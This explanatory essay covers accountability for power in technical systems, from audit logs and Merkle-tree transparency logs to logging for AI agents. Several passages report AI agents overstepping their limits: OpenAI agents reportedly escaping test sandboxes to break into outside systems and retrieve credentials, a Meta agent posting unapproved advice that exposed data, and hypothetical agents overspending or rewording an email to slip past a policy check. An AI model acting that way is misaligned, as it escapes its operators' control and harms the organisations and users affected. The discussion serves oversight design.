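# Logs, inspection and revocable authority as checks on power in technical systems

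## What makes power in a technical system unaccountable, and which tools can bound it?

Audit logs, inspection rights and bounded authority are three ways to restrain whoever can act on other people through a technical system. An audit log records actions in time order, along with who or what took them. An inspection right entitles someone, by law or by contract, to examine a system, its records or its staff. Authority is bounded if it covers only certain actions, expires on a set date, or can be withdrawn by someone else. Auditors, police forces and web-security engineers had versions of all three long before chatbots existed. Much of the current argument concerns the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), and AI agents, which are programs that use tools and accounts to carry out tasks without a person directing each step.

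A chatbot runs on a system prompt, a set of instructions that its operator writes and users usually do not see. An employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the system prompt of the chatbot Grok at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on a Wednesday in May 2025. Newsday (2025) reported that Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about baseball, video games or the renaming of a streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent it a photograph from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. She concluded that somebody had hard-coded the reply, because chatbot answers normally vary and these varied little. Late on Thursday, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and said that whoever made it had bypassed the company's code review.

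Nobody outside xAI could have seen that change happen. Without being seen, an administrator with this kind of access can often also read what users have typed and let other people in. Reading users' conversations is routine at some companies. OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors to read excerpts of real ChatGPT conversations, according to leaked documents that 404 Media obtained and International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily* summarises. A filter first removes names and addresses, though OpenAI concedes that it misses some identifying details. Some of the users had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation confidential.

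### Information, discussion, consequences

A person with such powers may use them well and still not be accountable for how they use them. The standard definition of accountability comes from the study of government. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which sought a test for whether European Union officials were accountable, defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor (here, the power holder) is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, such as a court, a regulator, a parliament or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

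Bovens's definition of accountability requires that the actor could face consequences, whether or not any are ever imposed. Without that possibility, he argues, the actor is only volunteering information. The consequences can include a fine, a minister's resignation or a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum can impose them, as when an ombudsman publishes findings and parliament applies the pressure. Bovens does not count transparency alone as accountability. Open records help a forum, but publishing documents does not oblige anyone to read them or the actor to answer questions about them.

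Andrew Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the scheme to AI and finds all three parts in the Magna Carta of 1215. Under clause 61, the barons elected twenty-five of their number. Any four could take a complaint to the king and claim redress, backed by the whole body and its soldiers. Kun models AI accountability as a sequence of states: a person delegates a task to an AI system, a forum requests an explanation, somebody responds, the two sides debate, the forum judges and sanctions, and the developer updates the system. He includes the update because he thinks sanctions are meant to improve later conduct.

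By this standard, accountability in the Grok affair looks weak. Some information was released, but *Manipulation of the system prompt*, from heise online, noted that xAI never explained how an unauthorised person had such extensive access to the prompt, or why nobody noticed at first. There was hardly any discussion, since xAI and X did not answer reporters' emails and the company gave its account in a post. Any consequences for the person responsible were out of public view, since CNN reported that xAI blamed a "rogue employee" without identifying them. In February, somebody had already instructed Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump, which an xAI co-founder attributed to an employee who changed the prompt without asking anyone. An employee could still get a political instruction into the prompt in May, whatever xAI had done after February.

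Power can escape accountability when any one of information, discussion or sanction is missing. Houston's school district lacked information. It rated its teachers with a proprietary algorithm and used the ratings to decide on dismissals and merit pay, but neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software produced them. The teachers won in court and the district gave up the algorithm, but by Kun's account this took about a decade. Kun offers a 2020 audit of the hiring-software company pymetrics as an example of accountability done well, but even that audit lacked discussion. The company gave the auditors the information they asked for, and they reached their verdict without debating it with the company. The sanction was publication, and the company had thirty days to fix any fault first.

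Consequences are even harder to secure, because a powerful enough actor can refuse to take part. Carmakers submit to vehicle inspections because the law requires it, and makers of network equipment submit to testing because customers will not buy a Wi-Fi hotspot that fails to connect. Kun found that, as of late 2025, neither legal nor market pressure was strong enough to bind AI products reliably. He dismisses Reid Hoffman and Greg Beato's proposal that dissatisfied customers should do the disciplining, comparing it to a king telling his barons that they are free to leave England if he plunders too much.

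Anthropic now uses similar tests in training its AI model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values the company wants the model to have, lists three "key questions" about an attempt to use or gain power: whether people widely recognise the process as fair, whether the power is subject to "meaningful checks" such as elections, courts, a free press and institutional oversight, and whether the action is open or relies on concealment.

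Suzanne Nossel, a member of the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions, objects in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that Anthropic offers users no appeal, remedy or independent review (she writes for herself, not for the Board). Her objection is sound on Bovens's definition of accountability. Anthropic has published a standard and promises to be open about where Claude falls short of it. That gives the public information and something to judge by, but it does not create a forum that the company has to answer to.

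### The organisation, the insider and the agent

"Power holder" covers three quite different things, and which one did the harm affects who can do anything about it.

The organisation itself may be the one acting. In July 2026 a security researcher who goes by the name Cereblab examined the network traffic of Grok Build, xAI's coding tool. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Илон Маск пообещал удалить все данные пользователей после скандала с утечкой кода* (2026) that the tool was copying users' entire code repositories, with their full history of changes, to xAI's cloud storage. In a test with a 12-gigabyte repository, the tool sent about 192 kilobytes to the model and uploaded 5.1 gigabytes to storage. A dummy password that Cereblab had planted appeared unmasked in the copy. Switching off the setting "Improve the model" didn't stop the uploads, because it controlled only whether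 the data was used for training. Some hours after Cereblab published, xAI's servers began sending the tool a new parameter that stopped the uploads, but the company issued no notice. Musk then promised to delete all the user data. There is no evidence that xAI misused the code, nor any explanation of how outsiders could confirm the deletion.

A privileged insider is someone whose job gives them access they can use for their own ends. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, in The Indian Express, cites five unnamed people who say staff warned that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details behind many of its projects. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against both insiders and outside attackers. US prosecutors have charged a man with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room while he was an OpenAI engineer.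 According to a court filing, he also used an AI tool meant for employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, which would mean he didn't need to break in to search for them.

AI agents are the newest holders of power in technical systems. They have it because somebody gave them credentials or network access, or because they found a way to get them. Yeni Şafak reports in *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling* that OpenAI's agents escaped restricted test environments in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A month earlier, one of the company's models had got into a non-public system of Services Australia, a government agency, and retrieved internal files and credentials.

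An organisation can hold its employees and its AI agents to account. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers for breaking its rules on access to information, and it tightened its agents' network restrictions after the break-ins. But nobody inside OpenAI can hold the company itself to account in the same way. This is one reason to be careful when a company attributes an event to a rogue employee. The explanation may be true, but it also shifts the inquiry from the company, which only outsiders can judge, to a person whom the company judges in private.

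It is often unclear who acted. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider cannot work out who did what. AI agents add to the number of contributors. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* (2026) describes a Meta engineer who asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. The agent posted its answer to an internal forum without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the incorrect advice, and for almost two hours engineers without clearance could see sensitive company and user data. Meta's spokesperson stressed that the agent had changed nothing itself and that the employee should have checked the advice, but the employee could fairly reply that Meta had deployed the agent.

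Anthropic also uses the phrase "many hands" to describe a check on power that it wants to preserve. Illegitimate seizures of power used to need the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who could stop one if enough of them refused. The company worries that AI could do their work instead, so it wants Claude to see itself as one of those hands and refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Involving many people therefore makes abuse harder to organise, although it also makes blame harder to assign. Replacing them with AI agents could remove that protection against abuse while leaving blame hard to assign.

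### What each tool adds

A complete public log of changes to Grok's prompt would have shown outsiders the time and wording of the edit without their having to wait for xAI's statement. The company promised something close to this and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, but the record soon proved incomplete. In July 2025, after Grok had produced antisemitic posts, xAI blamed a prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, could not find that line in the published history. He attributed the gap to staff updating the page by hand and urged xAI to automate the process.

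It is unclear whether xAI has kept publishing its system prompts. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text. The following April, Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products. xAI may have stopped, or Willison may not have thought its releases counted.

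Willison could catch the omission only because xAI had quoted the missing line. Companies usually don't disclose this kind of evidence, so inspection is needed. An inspector with access to the running system can compare the prompt in use with the published one and ask staff why they differ, which allows for discussion that a log alone cannot provide. Cryptographic methods can make a log hard to alter without detection, but they do not help if nobody made the entry.

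Limits on authority apply before anything has gone wrong. Bovens would class them as control, a broader category than accountability, which for him looks back at conduct. The argument for them is that review can come too late. Michael Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, imagines a city that lets a management platform set its own intermediate goals. The platform sends more police to districts with more recorded incidents, the patrols record more incidents, and the platform sends more police. No single step is plainly wrong, so the official who approves the output has no obvious error to catch. Santoro would have the city decide in advance what the system may optimise, which data it may use and when it must stop for a human decision, and write those terms into the purchase contract. Because the city is hypothetical, the example can't establish how often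 this happens, but it shows why a person at the end of the process may be a weak check.

A limit also caps the damage while people are still finding out what happened. If the authority lapses unless the forum renews it, the forum can withhold renewal without first winning a court case.

### When abuse does not pay

Much of the value of all this should lie in abuse that never takes place. Bovens observes that many actors anticipate a forum's negative verdict and adjust their conduct beforehand. For that to happen the verdict has to be likely enough and costly enough, and a rough model, simpler than any real case, makes the condition explicit. Abuse is deterred when

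p × d × q × s > g

where p is the chance of an inspection, d the chance that an inspection finds the abuse, q the chance that a sanction follows once it is found, s the size of the sanction, and g what the power holder gains, in the same units as s.

If p = 0.2, d = 0.5, q = 0.8, s = 200 and g = 10, the left side is 16, which exceeds 10, so abuse is deterred. If the power holder keeps poor logs and d falls to 0.25, the left side drops to 8 and abuse is no longer deterred. Halving q instead, perhaps because the regulator is timid or the company has good lawyers, has the same effect. Because the terms multiply, a power holder who wants to escape can work on whichever is easiest to weaken. With d at 0.25, a legislature could restore deterrence by raising the fine s above 250, but if q is zero, no fine is large enough.

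Good logs raise d. Inspection rights raise p, and also d if the inspector can see enough. Bounded authority mostly lowers g. If narrower permissions cut the gain from 10 to 5, even the weakened 8 is enough. If the forum can revoke a permission by its own decision, q also rises.

The model leaves out delay, penalties on innocent people and the harm that abuse does to others. If the sanction arrives ten years late, as relief did for the Houston teachers, and the power holder discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, a sanction of 200 is worth about 77 today and the left side of the inequality falls from 16 to roughly 6. If sloppy inspections impose an expected penalty of 7 on honest people, abusing power adds only 9 to the expected penalty, and abuse is again the better choice for the power holder. The variable g measures only the power holder's gain. A small gain to an insider can be a catastrophe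 for the people whose records leak, so a forum might want a much wider margin than the inequality requires.

The calculation also rests on assumptions about who is making it. People act on the odds they perceive, which may be far from the real ones, and the Meta engineer who followed bad advice was not weighing odds at all. In a company, the gain may go to the firm while the sanction falls on one employee. A sufficiently powerful actor can set its own q by capturing the forum or ignoring it. It is also unclear what s means for an AI agent, which pays no fines and has no career to lose. Its operator can retrain it or take away its credentials, but whether that prospect changes the agent's behavior depends on how the developer trained it. Narrow permissions limit the agent whether or not it cares about these consequences, provided it cannot get around them.

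## How can a log be made hard to falsify?

A log helps catch abuse only if the abuser cannot edit it afterwards, and most logs are easy to edit. An ordinary log is a text file or database table to which programs add a line whenever something happens. The machine's administrator, or an intruder who gains administrator rights, can delete a line, and nothing in the log will show that it existed.

DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates that websites use to prove their identity, kept logs of this kind. In the summer of 2011 an intruder took over all eight servers that managed its certificates, and most of the servers' logs were stored on the servers themselves. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), an investigation for the Dutch government, found that the intruder had deleted or altered database records. The investigators could treat a suspicious entry as a hint,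 but they could infer nothing from the absence of one. They identified 531 false certificates, and there may have been more, because they also found serial numbers that matched nothing in the company's official records.

The simplest way to make a log hard to falsify is to send every entry immediately to a machine that the administrator cannot access. Editing the original then achieves little. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, say that the problem of protecting a log on an untrusted machine does not arise where a fast, reliable channel to a trusted one is always open. They also mention a low-tech version used by Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a network computer while tracking an intruder, because nobody can delete a printed line over a network. More elaborate cryptography is worth using where the connection is intermittent, or where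 readers have no reason to trust whoever holds the copy.

### Chaining the entries

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte hash. The same input always produces the same hash, changing a single comma produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash. Someone who has only the 32-byte hash of a file can therefore check whether the file has changed, even if it is several gigabytes long.

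A hash chain applies this to a log by mixing each entry with the hash before it:

C_i = H(C_{i−1} ‖ X_i)

Here X_i is the i-th entry, H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and C_i is the new chain value. If the administrator alters entry 40 of a 100-entry log, the fortieth chain value and every later one change. Anyone who wrote down the old hundredth value can recompute the chain and see that the new hundredth value doesn't match.

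A hash chain gives little protection if nobody has recorded a recent chain value. The administrator can alter entry 40, recompute the sixty-one hashes from that entry onward in a fraction of a second, and present a consistent chain. To prevent this, either someone outside must hold a recent chain value, or the recomputation must require a secret that the administrator no longer has.

### Erasing the keys

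Schneier and Kelsey's method, also published in a journal as *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), uses a secret key that changes with each entry. The logging machine shares the starting key, A₀, with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry, it extends the hash chain and uses the current key to compute an authentication tag on the new chain value. The tag is a short code that nobody can produce without that key. The logging machine then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old key beyond recovery.

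A hash is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, so an intruder who takes over after entry 100 finds the key for entry 101 but cannot work out the key for entry 100. He can still delete old entries but cannot write replacements with valid tags. The trusted machine can derive every key from A₀, and it will detect the gap the next time the two machines are in contact. A closing record stops him from cutting off the end of a finished log and passing the rest off as complete. The logging machine also encrypts each entry with a key derived in the same way, so the intruder cannot read the earlier entries.

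An intruder who arrives after the machine has written an entry but before it has replaced the key can still rewrite that entry. From then on, he also controls what the machine logs, and cryptography cannot stop him from wiping the disk. Any detection has to wait until the next contact with the trusted machine, so the designer must decide how often the machines should connect, given how often break-ins are likely. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that several machines also copy one another's chain values into their own logs, so that anyone rewriting one log would have to rewrite the others as well.

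For accountability, the bigger weakness of this scheme is that it assumes the people who set up the log are honest. It protects the log against later threats, such as a hacker or an employee who turns dishonest. But the organisation that owns the machine can secretly keep a copy of A₀ from the start. Whoever runs the trusted machine has that key by design and could forge any entry. If the company itself holds the power, outsiders need a log they can check without sharing a secret with its operator.

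### A tree in place of a chain

Crosby and Wallach (2009) designed a log for that situation in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. They treat the operator as untrusted from the first entry. After each entry, the operator must sign and publish a short summary of the whole log so far, and outside auditors can demand proof that the summaries agree with one another. They aim to make the log tamper-evident, meaning that auditors can detect a later change even if they could not prevent it.

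A hash chain can provide such proofs, but at great expense, because an auditor cannot skip any of the entries in between. In a log of 80 million entries, proving that a randomly chosen one is present takes 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes. Crosby and Wallach's prototype did it in about 3 kilobytes, by arranging the hashes in what is known as a Merkle tree. With eight entries the tree looks like this:

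```
                  root
             /            \
         abcd              efgh
        /    \            /    \
      ab      cd        ef      gh
     /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
    a    b  c    d    e    f  g    h
```

The letters a to h are the hashes of the eight entries. Hashing a and b together gives ab, hashing ab and cd together gives abcd, and hashing abcd and efgh together gives the root. The operator signs the root and the number of entries, and publishes both. The root is only 32 bytes long, but it depends on every entry, so any change to the log would change the root.

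Suppose a reader has a copy of the third entry and wants to know whether it is in the log. The operator sends an inclusion proof, which consists of the three hashes d, ab and efgh. The reader hashes the entry to get c, then combines c with d to get cd, ab with cd to get abcd, and abcd with efgh. If the result equals the signed root, the entry is in the tree, in third place. The reader never sees the other seven entries, and the operator could fake the proof only by finding two inputs with the same hash.

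A consistency proof shows that a log's earlier entries haven't changed as the log has grown. Suppose an auditor kept the root from when the log had six entries, which was the hash of abcd and ef. The log now has eight entries, and the operator sends her the hashes abcd, ef and gh. She combines abcd with ef and checks the result against the old root. Then she combines ef with gh to get efgh, combines abcd with that, and checks the result against the new root. If both match, the first six entries are the same in both versions. If the operator had altered the second entry in the meantime, abcd would need one value to produce the old root and a different value to produce the new one.

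Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A log of 1,048,576 entries has 20 levels of hashing above its entries, so an inclusion proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *RFC 9162*, a specification for logs of web certificates that uses essentially the same tree, gives the maximum size of a consistency proof as one hash more than the number of levels, or 672 bytes here. The specification also adds a byte to the front of the data before hashing it, with one value for entries and another for pairs of hashes. Without this, somebody could pass off a pair of hashes from the middle of the tree as an entry.

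Crosby and Wallach also found a way to check whether an operator has left anything out of a search result. Each entry can carry a label such as "important", and each branch of the tree carries the label if anything below it does. Because the labels go into the hashes, an auditor who asks for all the important entries can verify that the answer is complete. The same technique lets an operator delete old records under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else.

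### One log for the regulator, another for the public

An operator can still cheat by showing different trees to different audiences, which is called a split view. Imagine that a company logs every system prompt its chatbot has used. It shows a regulator a tree in which the fifth prompt is harmless, and shows users a tree with the real prompt. Each tree is consistent with itself, so both sides receive valid inclusion and consistency proofs for as long as the company keeps them apart. Laurie and colleagues concede that until a remedy is in place, readers have to treat a log's operator as a trusted third party, and their specification leaves the remedy to others.

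Comparing roots can expose a split view. If the operator has signed two different roots for the same number of entries, the signatures are evidence it cannot deny. Crosby and Wallach propose that everyone who deals with the log pass on the signed summaries they receive, a practice called gossip. Gossip works as long as each summary reaches at least one honest auditor who then asks for consistency proofs. The operator could also publish its summaries where every auditor looks.

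An independent party called a witness makes the comparison routine. It stores the last root it saw, asks for a consistency proof whenever a new root appears, and countersigns the new root only if the proof holds. It needs a few hundred bytes for this and never has to read the entries. Readers ignore any root without enough countersignatures.

Suppose a log has five witnesses and readers require four countersignatures on each root. Two conflicting roots would need eight countersignatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness refuses to do. If readers required only three, one dishonest witness might be enough. The stricter rule also makes the log more fragile, because readers can't accept a new root while two witnesses are offline. Neither rule gives readers any real assurance if the operator chose all five witnesses and pays them.

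### Certificate Transparency

The largest test of these ideas is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that grew out of the DigiNotar affair. A website presents visitors with a certificate in which a certificate authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. Browsers accept certificates from many authorities, and in 2011 any authority could vouch for any site without the site's owner finding out.

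The intruder at DigiNotar issued his first false certificate on 10 July 2011. The company noticed the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew of, but it missed one for google.com. Somebody used that certificate for weeks to impersonate Google and intercept its users' traffic, until the certificate's contents appeared publicly on 28 August. Hoogstraaten and colleagues put the number of victims at roughly 300,000, almost all of them in Iran. Their estimate comes from records the attack generated. Browsers that met the certificate asked DigiNotar's server whether it was still valid, and these requests came from 298,140 addresses. According to *Operation Black Tulip*, by the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA, DigiNotar did not promptly tell its customers or the authorities about the attack, which drove it into bankruptcy.

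Engineers at Google began work on a remedy, Certificate Transparency, that same year. An authority sends a preliminary version of each certificate to several public logs, all built as Merkle trees. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, a promise to add the certificate to the tree within a set time, by convention 24 hours. The authority puts the timestamps into the finished certificate, and browsers reject certificates that have too few. Chrome and Safari require two for a certificate valid for up to 180 days and three for a longer one. Firefox began to require two on desktop in February 2025 and on Android in November. An authority can still issue a certificate without logging it, but few customers will pay for one that sets off warnings in most browsers.

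The browser checks the log's signed promise to add the certificate. It could also ask the log for an inclusion proof, but the request would tell the log's operator which site the user was visiting. Laurie and colleagues calculate that a false certificate could be in use for up to 48 hours, twice the permitted delay, before anyone could find it in the log. Worse, an operator could sign the timestamp and never add the certificate. Browsers therefore check for timestamps from more than one log, though Hardenize, a security company, points out that several operators could collude. Its solution is to check whether certificates found in use are in the logs. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes software Google uses to test whether each log is available, includes the certificates it should and stays consistent. Security engineers aim to respond to problems within 24 hours.

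None of this identifies a false certificate, because a log's operator doesn't know which certificates a domain's owner requested. To find false certificates, a monitor fetches the newest signed root, downloads all the entries added since its last visit, confirms that they produce that root, and searches them for the domain names it is watching. If it finds a certificate that the owner didn't request, the owner can ask the authority to revoke it or complain to the browser makers. Monitoring takes a lot of storage, and one commercial monitor that keeps the contents of every log has a 51-terabyte database.

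Browser makers have also imposed logging as a penalty. After Symantec, then a large certificate authority, was found to have issued 187 certificates without the domain owners' knowledge, Google required it to log every new certificate from June 2016. Chrome began requiring this of all certificate authorities two years later.

By 2025 the original logs had grown so large that they were hard to run. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that also runs logs, issues more certificates in a day than existed in 2013. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, puts the yearly cloud bill for Let's Encrypt's logs at close to a million dollars. Six months of entries filled between 7 and 10 terabytes, and one test log failed when its database reached a limit of 16 terabytes. Several important logs, possibly including some run by other organizations, had missed the 24-hour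 deadline, and browser makers can stop trusting a log that does so.

Let's Encrypt therefore stopped writing to its old logs and planned to shut them down at the end of February 2026. In the newer design, the operator stores the tree in small static files of 256 items each, which ordinary web storage can serve cheaply. The operator adds a certificate to the tree before returning the timestamp, so it no longer has to promise to add the certificate later. Chrome accepts such logs if they add entries within a minute, according to *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*. In November 2025, Chrome's team proposed dropping the rule that every certificate must also have a timestamp from an old-style log. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, counted three operators with approved logs of the new kind by then.

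*Static Certificate Transparency*, from the certificate search service MerkleMap, objects that the new logs cannot look up a proof from a certificate's hash, and that Chrome's market share pushed the change through when a standards body should have decided it. The technical complaint is weaker, since the new timestamps include the entry's position in the tree and software can use that to find the proof. The complaint about process is harder to dismiss, because certificate authorities log their certificates knowing that browser makers can ruin them if they don't, and that leverage also lets Google set the terms for everyone else.

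### What the proofs leave out

A valid proof doesn't show that an entry was true when somebody wrote it. DigiNotar's intruder signed fraudulent certificates with the company's genuine keys, so a log would have accepted them and proved that it contained them. Crosby and Wallach state that a malicious user can insert garbage, and that their design only keeps the garbage from changing afterwards. The same problem arises when an AI agent records its own actions, because a Merkle tree would preserve any errors or inventions along with the rest of the agent's account.

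A proof also cannot reveal an action that nobody entered in the log. DigiNotar's staff activated its signing keys with smartcards, but the company could not produce a record of whether or when they had done so during the break-in. Similarly, a Merkle tree of Grok's published prompts would still have lacked the line that Willison found missing from them.

Certificate Transparency avoids this problem by making the log entry a condition of the action. The main browsers reject certificates that lack timestamps from a log. Laurie and colleagues note that the same kind of log could hold any binary data. A phone could then refuse a software update that is not in a public log, and a company's servers could refuse to load an unlogged system prompt. But a browser maker can reject certificates from an authority it does not control, while xAI runs the servers that would have to reject its own prompts.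 Someone outside the company would need a way to confirm that those servers do reject unlogged prompts.

Even for certificates, the condition has had exceptions. Chrome applies it only to certificates from authorities it trusts by default (DeBlasio, 2026, *Change to Chrome's CT policy*). Customers of DigiCert, a large authority, could opt out of logging until June 2026, when Google began to require authorities to log every certificate.

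Finally, a proof cannot establish that anyone has read the log. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for the address 1.1.1.1 without permission. The internet company Cloudflare runs a public service at that address, which millions of devices use to look up websites. Fina put the certificates in the public logs. Cloudflare runs a log of its own and alerts its customers to suspicious certificates, yet it missed all twelve for a year and a half. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that the company's alerts did not work for certificates issued to numerical addresses. Its filtering was also too poor for the volume of notices, so staff had not switched on alerts for all of its domains.

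Outsiders noticed the certificates first, and someone posted about them on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Two people reported them to Cloudflare over the next two days, but their reports went astray inside the company. Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, described the case on a public mailing list on 3 September, when three of the certificates, including one from May, were still valid. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, but it calls the discovery lucky, because most of the software that connects to 1.1.1.1 does not require certificates to be in a log. Fina says that the certificates were internal tests and that it has destroyed the private keys, which Cloudflare has no way to verify.

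## What should be logged, and who is harmed by the record?

Even a log that nobody can alter is of little use if it omits what an investigator needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) describes a company's AI agent that looks up customer records and then emails someone on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it shouldn't have. The log shows the lookup and the email, but not that the agent had first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, or that the agent changed the content and a person approved the new version. Without a record of those steps, nobody can tell an ordinary email from one that evaded the check.

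To reconstruct a decision, an outsider must know who acted, on whose behalf and with what permission, which version of the model was running, what information it received, which tools it called, and what happened as a result. Developers already keep many of these details, but mainly for debugging. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message, but not which request authorised the recipient or which company policy allowed the message.

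A model's name in a log may not identify the model for long, since a provider can change the model behind the name. TRACE, a testing tool described in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), therefore records both the model the researcher requested and the one the provider reports. It also saves everything the model receives before each call, so researchers don't have to guess the agent's input from its output. The agent has no access to the logging software.

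A single missing field can make a rule impossible to check. If a company requires a person's approval for any payment above €500 but its log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell whether those payments complied, no matter how many entries the log contains. Nian and colleagues prove this formally, though they concede that the result is not deep. They also warn that a gap in a log is ambiguous, because a missing approval step may mean that nobody approved the payment or that nobody recorded the approval.

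People disagree about how much of an agent's reasoning to keep. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to log how the agent broke down its goal and which plans it rejected. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) also calls for a record of the options the agent considered, but concedes that the giver and receiver of an account may disagree about what is relevant. An agent's written reasoning may not match what caused its action, so it can't replace a record of its tool calls.

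### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal for finding out who uses AI agents, where, how and why. It considered three measures: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

An agent identifier shows people that they are dealing with an AI agent, and perhaps which one. It could be a watermark on an image or a line of text attached to a website request. The most specific kind identifies an instance, which is a single running copy of an agent. It can also link to an "agent card" that names the developer and the user and lists the agent's permissions. A regulator looking into a financial scam could use the identifier to find the deployer, the company that runs the agent, and ask it to investigate or shut the agent down.

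In real-time monitoring, software checks an agent's actions as they happen and can pause them, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud. It works best for clear rules such as spending caps, but it can also catch patterns across many agents, such as prices that move together. Nobody has to keep a record of the activity, which suits customers with trade secrets, but without one an outsider has nothing to examine later.

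Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs. The deployer can log everything the agent does, while a shop or bank the agent deals with can log only its own interactions with the agent. Chan and colleagues would require more detailed logs where the risk is higher. They also think some logs should be kept after the agent is no longer in use, because bias in a hiring agent, for example, may take a long time to detect. These measures are hard to apply to people who download an agent and run it on their own hardware.

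Developers have adopted little of this, at least in public. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined what the developers of 30 prominent agents had disclosed by the end of 2025. For 21 of the agents, it found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Seven agents had stable published details that websites could use to recognise them, and six imitated the traffic of a person using the Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically so that websites could verify where they came from. Ten agents gave users a detailed trace of their actions, and another six gave a summary of their reasoning.

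Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and companies commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries, so some developers may log more than they disclose. But someone harmed by an agent can hardly ask for a log without knowing that an agent was involved. Amazon has threatened legal action against the AI search company Perplexity because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent.

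### Chains of agents

Work from 2025 and 2026 deals mostly with tasks that pass through several agents. One agent may take a person's request, another may divide it into steps, a third may look up information, and a software tool may carry out the final action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that each of them can have a valid identity even if no record connects the final action to the task the person authorised.

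*SARC* (2026) proposes that each log entry list the whole chain, starting with the person who made the request, and identify which agent chose the action and which carried it out. The entry would also state the authority left at the end of the chain, which is limited to what everyone in the chain was allowed to do. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) adds that a reviewer should be able to judge all this from the record alone, without rerunning the task or looking up permissions that may have changed since.

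Delay is a weak reason not to keep such records. Nian and colleagues report on software that checks every tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record of it. The software added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. But it recorded only the agent that made the call and its session, not the rest of the chain.

It is also unclear who should join the pieces of the record together. The Singapore Consensus gives the job to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that distributes tasks among agents. That should work inside one company. But *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, predicts that agents will increasingly deal with the agents of other organisations, sometimes on the open internet, where no central authority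 governs them. Each organisation may then hold a fragment of the record, and perhaps nobody has a duty to assemble the fragments.

### A purchase by a sub-agent

Suppose that Ana, an office manager, tells her company's AI assistant to buy twenty chairs for at most €3,000. The assistant starts a sub-agent to compare suppliers and place the order, and the sub-agent spends €4,600. The company's log contains this entry:

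```
14:02:11   model: M-5   action: purchase   amount: €4,600   status: completed
```

The entry names only the model, M-5, and the company may have had forty copies of it running that afternoon. The log doesn't connect the purchase to Ana or mention a spending limit, so nobody can tell from it whether the purchase exceeded one. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes that systems often record an agent's action as if the user had taken it. If the supplier's system does this, its log would wrongly show that Ana spent the €4,600 herself.

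A fuller entry names the instance and its principal, the person for whom it acts:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Acting instance | buyer-7f3, started by assistant-02c |
| Principal and task | Ana, task 881 |
| Ana's permission | 20 chairs, up to €3,000 |
| Permission passed to buyer-7f3 | 20 chairs, up to €5,000 |
| Model | M-5 requested, M-5.1 reported by the provider |
| Input | Instructions from assistant-02c; supplier's price list |
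| Tool call | Order 20 chairs for €4,600 |
| Approval | Not requested |
| Result | Supplier accepted the order |

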